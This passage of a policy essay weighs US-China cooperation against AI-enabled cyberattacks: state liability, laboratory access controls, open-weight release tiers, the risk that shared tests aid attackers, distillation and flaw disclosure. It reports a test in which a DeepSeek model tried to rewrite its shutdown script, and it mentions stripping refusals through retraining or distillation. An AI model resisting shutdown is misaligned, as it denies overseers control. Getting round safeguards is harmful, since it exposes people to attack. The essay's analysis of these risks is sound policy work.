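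Governments could also agree to take responsibility for those results, whatever they had intended. Under a 1972 space convention that both countries have joined, a state that launches a space object is already liable for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada demanded compensation, and Moscow eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI agents would give each government a reason to test its agents carefully, and would make it much harder for a government to excuse an attack by saying it did not order it. But the rule would work only if the victim could trace the agent to its owner, and agents are harder to trace than satellites.

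Governments would probably resist such strict responsibility for agents that private companies run. Under the less strict UN norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful attacks, and should take reasonable steps to stop any it learns of. In 2021, the UN experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. That may have been sensible when an intrusion took months, but AI agents can now complete one in hours. A government that waited for a complaint before acting could follow the norms and still act too late to stop the attack.

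## Could they jointly limit dangerous AI models and warn each other of software flaws?

Promises not to attack certain targets restrain governments, but criminals would ignore them. To stop criminals too, the United States and China would have to control the AI models attackers use or repair the software flaws they exploit. The two countries could probably agree on how laboratories should guard their models and report incidents. Testing models together would be riskier, because a good test of hacking ability can help a developer train a model to hack better. Both countries would also gain from repairing many software flaws, although their intelligence agencies may want to keep some secret.

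### Controls at the laboratories

A laboratory can measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it. American companies publish some of their results, and the US government runs its own tests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many public services, but these mainly concern the content a model produces. Chinese companies have tended to keep tests of dangerous abilities confidential. Digitimes reported in 2025 that the Chinese companies feared losing the market's confidence, whereas American companies published risk reports partly to help raise money.

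Government institutes that test AI models would be natural partners for an exchange. China's counterpart to the American and British institutes, CnAISDA, has existed since 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. But Brookings notes that the international network of such institutes started in 2024 without China.

Laboratories can also check who uses a model's strongest hacking functions. OpenAI at first let only trusted testers use these functions in GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and in July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users. In December the Chinese company MiniMax also restricted access, leaving some abilities out of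 the public version of its M4 model and offering them to a few Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026).

These checks exclude foreigners as well as criminals. A Chinese hospital can't use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own systems, and an American utility can't use the restricted version of M4. Brookings considers Chinese access to the best American models too politically sensitive even to discuss. The two countries could more easily agree on whom to refuse. If OpenAI bans a gang for attacking hospitals, it could send the gang's account details to DeepSeek so that DeepSeek's online service refuses the gang too.

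A thief who copies a model's parameters escapes all such checks. American officials worry that China may be the thief, so no American laboratory is likely to show Chinese inspectors its defenses. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the two countries could still develop common standards for protecting parameters while keeping their own arrangements secret. They note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks made both countries safer, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

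Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring how customers used its model. Under China's 2023 rules, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must restrict that user's service, keep records and inform the authorities. American companies mostly decide for themselves what to report about their users, although California has required large developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026.

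### Letting laboratories police themselves

Before the September summit, Washington floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to a single anonymous source in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

This would be faster than diplomacy and would not need a treaty or a new regulator, which suits an administration that opposes global governance of AI. Companies within each country also have some practice at cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). In China, 17 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by early 2025.

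But a laboratory that polices itself may miss its own failures, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. It may also keep quiet about a failure it finds, since its competitors would be among the first to hear. Self-policing would probably work best for sharing information about outside attackers, such as the internet addresses a gang uses or the wording that gets past a model's safeguards. A legal duty to report would be more reliable for escapes by a laboratory's own agents.

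### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer check who uses the model, monitor how they use it, or withdraw it. The filters around the developer's online service don't come with the download, and users can retrain the model so that it refuses less. In a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with such filters and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

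Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish their models anyway. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's by being cheaper and letting customers adapt them and run them on their own machines. Open release also helps China embed its technology in other countries' systems. DeepSeek argues that openness promotes research, lets outsiders inspect its models and strengthens society's defenses.

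The defensive argument has some force. A small bank without access to Mythos can download a Chinese model and use it to search its own software for flaws without showing its code to anyone. Limits would stop defenders who follow the rules from doing this, while criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded.

Brookings warns Washington against using the AI talks to press for limits on open models. Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the US government itself encourages American companies to publish such models. This is a good tactical argument, but the models are still dangerous. Criminals can use them against Chinese banks too, so Beijing has its own reasons to restrict the strongest ones.

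A delay in publishing a model's weights may be easier to accept than a ban. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, as in the earlier example, a 90-day delay would leave one machine in eight exposed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after releasing the model, and a delay of that length would leave about half the machines exposed. Any delay helps only if defenders can use the model, or something equally good, to find the flaws in the meantime.

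### China's new caution

In July 2026, Chinese officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts thought regulation might soon change. Later that month, Xi called in one speech for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance open source with security and control.

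Some companies have moved first. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which it decides separately whether to release a model online and whether to publish its weights. Under the policy, as described in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), DeepSeek will remove its online service's filters when testing every model it plans to publish, since people who download the model won't have them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with those that other developers have already released.

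| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a wide safety margin |

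The comparison makes sense for one company, because a model no better than those already available adds little danger. It works less well if every company uses it, because each release can make the next one easier to approve. Suppose a DeepSeek model can break into 70% of a set of test networks and the best open-weight model manages 60%, which puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that manages 75%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. An agreement between the two countries could prevent this by setting a fixed threshold, such as the ability to get through a hardened network without help.

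Outsiders also have little say in DeepSeek's decisions, because the committee is made up of company staff and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Still, the policy is a real change for a developer whose models many ARTEX users chose, and it gives American negotiators a Chinese standard to build on.

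### When a safety test helps the attacker

A test of hacking ability contains tasks and a scorer, and developers need the same two things to train a model by trial and error. A government that shares its best test with a rival may therefore help the rival's laboratories train a model that is better at hacking.

Bucknall and colleagues describe other ways that tests can help developers make models more capable. Testers look for instructions that get the best performance from a model, and developers can use those instructions too. For example, telling early models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A score on a dangerous task also gives developers a target to aim for. Tests of hacking ability may also reveal secrets about a country's own systems.

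Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in each area could make the most advanced AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that the first two areas in the table below are less difficult than the others.

| Area | Example | Main risks |
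|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a rival may hide a backdoor |
| Common procedures and standards | A shared definition of an AI incident | A country may shape the standard to suit its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Joint computers for safety research | A rival may use them to build stronger models |
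| Tests of models | Measuring hacking ability | Methods and test results may help a rival improve its models |

This ranking partly conflicts with Brookings' proposal that the two governments exchange methods for testing models' hacking ability. The governments could reconcile the ranking with the proposal by sharing procedures, such as when to test and which safeguards to switch off, while keeping the test tasks secret. Each country would then report only a broad result, such as whether a model had broken into a hardened network.

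The governments would still need to know that their secret tests measured roughly the same thing. Chinese open-weight models could help, since both countries can download them. If American and Chinese testers ranked the same ten models in a similar order, they would have some reason to trust each other's ratings of models that only one side could examine. This would reduce honest misunderstandings, though a government could still lie about a secret model.

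### The accusations of distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another AI model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

In June 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", TNW reported. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar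 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dispute makes cooperation on safety harder. To check an American model, Chinese testers would have to send it thousands of difficult questions and record the answers, which is also how a company would distill it. The American laboratory could limit the number of questions or run the test itself, but the Chinese testers would then have less reason to trust the result.

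Distillation is also a security concern because a developer can use it to copy a model's skill at hacking without its refusals, by choosing which answers to train on. This gives Washington a reason to raise distillation in talks about cyberattacks, but Beijing may see that as another attempt to slow Chinese companies, particularly if American officials offer nothing in return. Common procedures for reporting incidents are a better place to start, since they don't require either country to open its models to the other.

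### Who learns about a software flaw first

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker in private and give it time to prepare a patch. They publish the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives defenders a head start and puts pressure on slow companies. It works only if few people know about the flaw in the meantime.

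Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that makes network products must report a flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Few companies can write and test a patch that quickly, so the ministry often learns of the flaw before any customer can fix it. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher may warn Microsoft about a flaw in its products but may not warn CISA.

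Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shares these reports with a body run by the Ministry of State Security. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits that explanation, but hackers can also find flaws themselves or buy them, so it is hard to know how much the rule has helped them.

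Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to record events, shows how this can hurt both countries. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in it and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Apache's patch protected both American and Chinese companies. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies may have concluded that they should tell Beijing first.

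The United States does not generally require companies to hand over flaws in this way, but its agencies find and buy flaws themselves. Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to keep secret. Under a 2017 charter, representatives of intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying or military operations against how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. If they choose to disclose the flaw, they normally tell the maker within seven business days. Each year, they must review any decision to keep a flaw secret.

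The US process has exceptions, such as for some flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners. The US government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not publish how many it withheld. China could fairly object that it cannot check whether the process favors disclosure as much as American officials claim.

AI changes this calculation because a secret flaw is less valuable if someone else will soon find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that outsiders will find a given flaw within three years is 1 − 0.943³, or 16%. If AI raised the annual rate to a hypothetical 40%, the three-year chance would be 78%. Agencies would then have a stronger reason to report flaws, and they could use AI to find replacements. But an agency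 that expects others to find a flaw soon might hurry to use it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Disclosure is harder when the flaw is in mathematics that thousands of products share. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that its designers had proposed as a US standard. Halving the strength of a key that takes 2^128 steps to break would leave 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The other attack worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

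Publication worked well in this case. The designers of HAWK withdrew the scheme the next day, before companies had built it into their products. Anyone could check the attack by running the code to see whether it recovered keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The AES result was harder to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing older cryptography with methods meant to resist quantum computers.

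The next findings affected cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies had told the US government but did not publish their methods or name the affected systems.

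Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the agency told them in an advisory to list where they used public-key cryptography and to deal first with equipment they could not patch. Public-key cryptography lets strangers set up a secure connection and check each other's signatures. The same week, Anthropic published unrelated research that slightly reduced its confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though it found no practical way to break them. Operators may therefore have to replace their cryptography more than once.

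Accounts conflict on what the government asked the laboratories to do. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did pause. But the joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed the reports.

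The case for secrecy is strong while most systems remain exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, and US federal agencies have until 2030. If criminals learned to forge digital signatures before then, they could disguise malicious code as a manufacturer's patch and send it to a power company's equipment. Many old controllers may never support the new cryptography.

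But keeping a weakness secret doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who finds it too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Chinese laboratories already seem to be doing similar work. According to Ma, MiniMax found that its M4 model could break published cryptographic methods that nobody was known to have broken before. Those methods may not be widely used, but the result suggests that an American pause would delay such discoveries for only a limited time.

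Knowing which systems to replace first would help China's banks, but it would also show China's intelligence services where to search for the weakness. If they found it, they could read any encrypted American messages they have stored, and the NSA would be tempted to do the same with Chinese messages. December's public warning was a reasonable compromise because it told defenders everywhere what to do without explaining the attack. A private warning to Beijing could safely add advice about which equipment to replace first, but probably not the mathematics of the attack.

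### Which flaws both countries would gain from fixing

The two governments have the most to gain from repairing flaws that criminals or AI agents are already using. Once others know about a flaw, an intelligence agency loses less by reporting it.

| Flaw | Would both countries gain? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One that criminals or AI agents already exploit | Yes | Delay in sharing the warning |
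| One in open-source software that both countries use | Usually | An agency may be using it to spy |
| One in safety equipment sold in both countries | Yes, in peacetime | Military plans for sabotage |
| A weakness in widely used cryptography | Yes, for banks and infrastructure | Agencies want to read each other's messages |
| One in a product that only one country uses | No | The other country may want to exploit it |

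Each government could report a flaw directly to the people who can repair it, and use the incident channel only to say that operators should install the patch urgently. The two governments would then not have to send each other the technical details. The patch would also protect third countries. If the maintainer is a volunteer, the governments could pay for someone to check the report and test the patch, since maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

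China would need to change its rules, or at least how it enforces them, so that companies could report a flaw to the product's maker first and the ministry later without fear of punishment. The United States could promise in return to disclose any flaw in shared safety equipment, even one useful for spying. Neither government could verify that the other had disclosed everything, but each would see the resulting patches and could install them without trusting whoever found the flaw.
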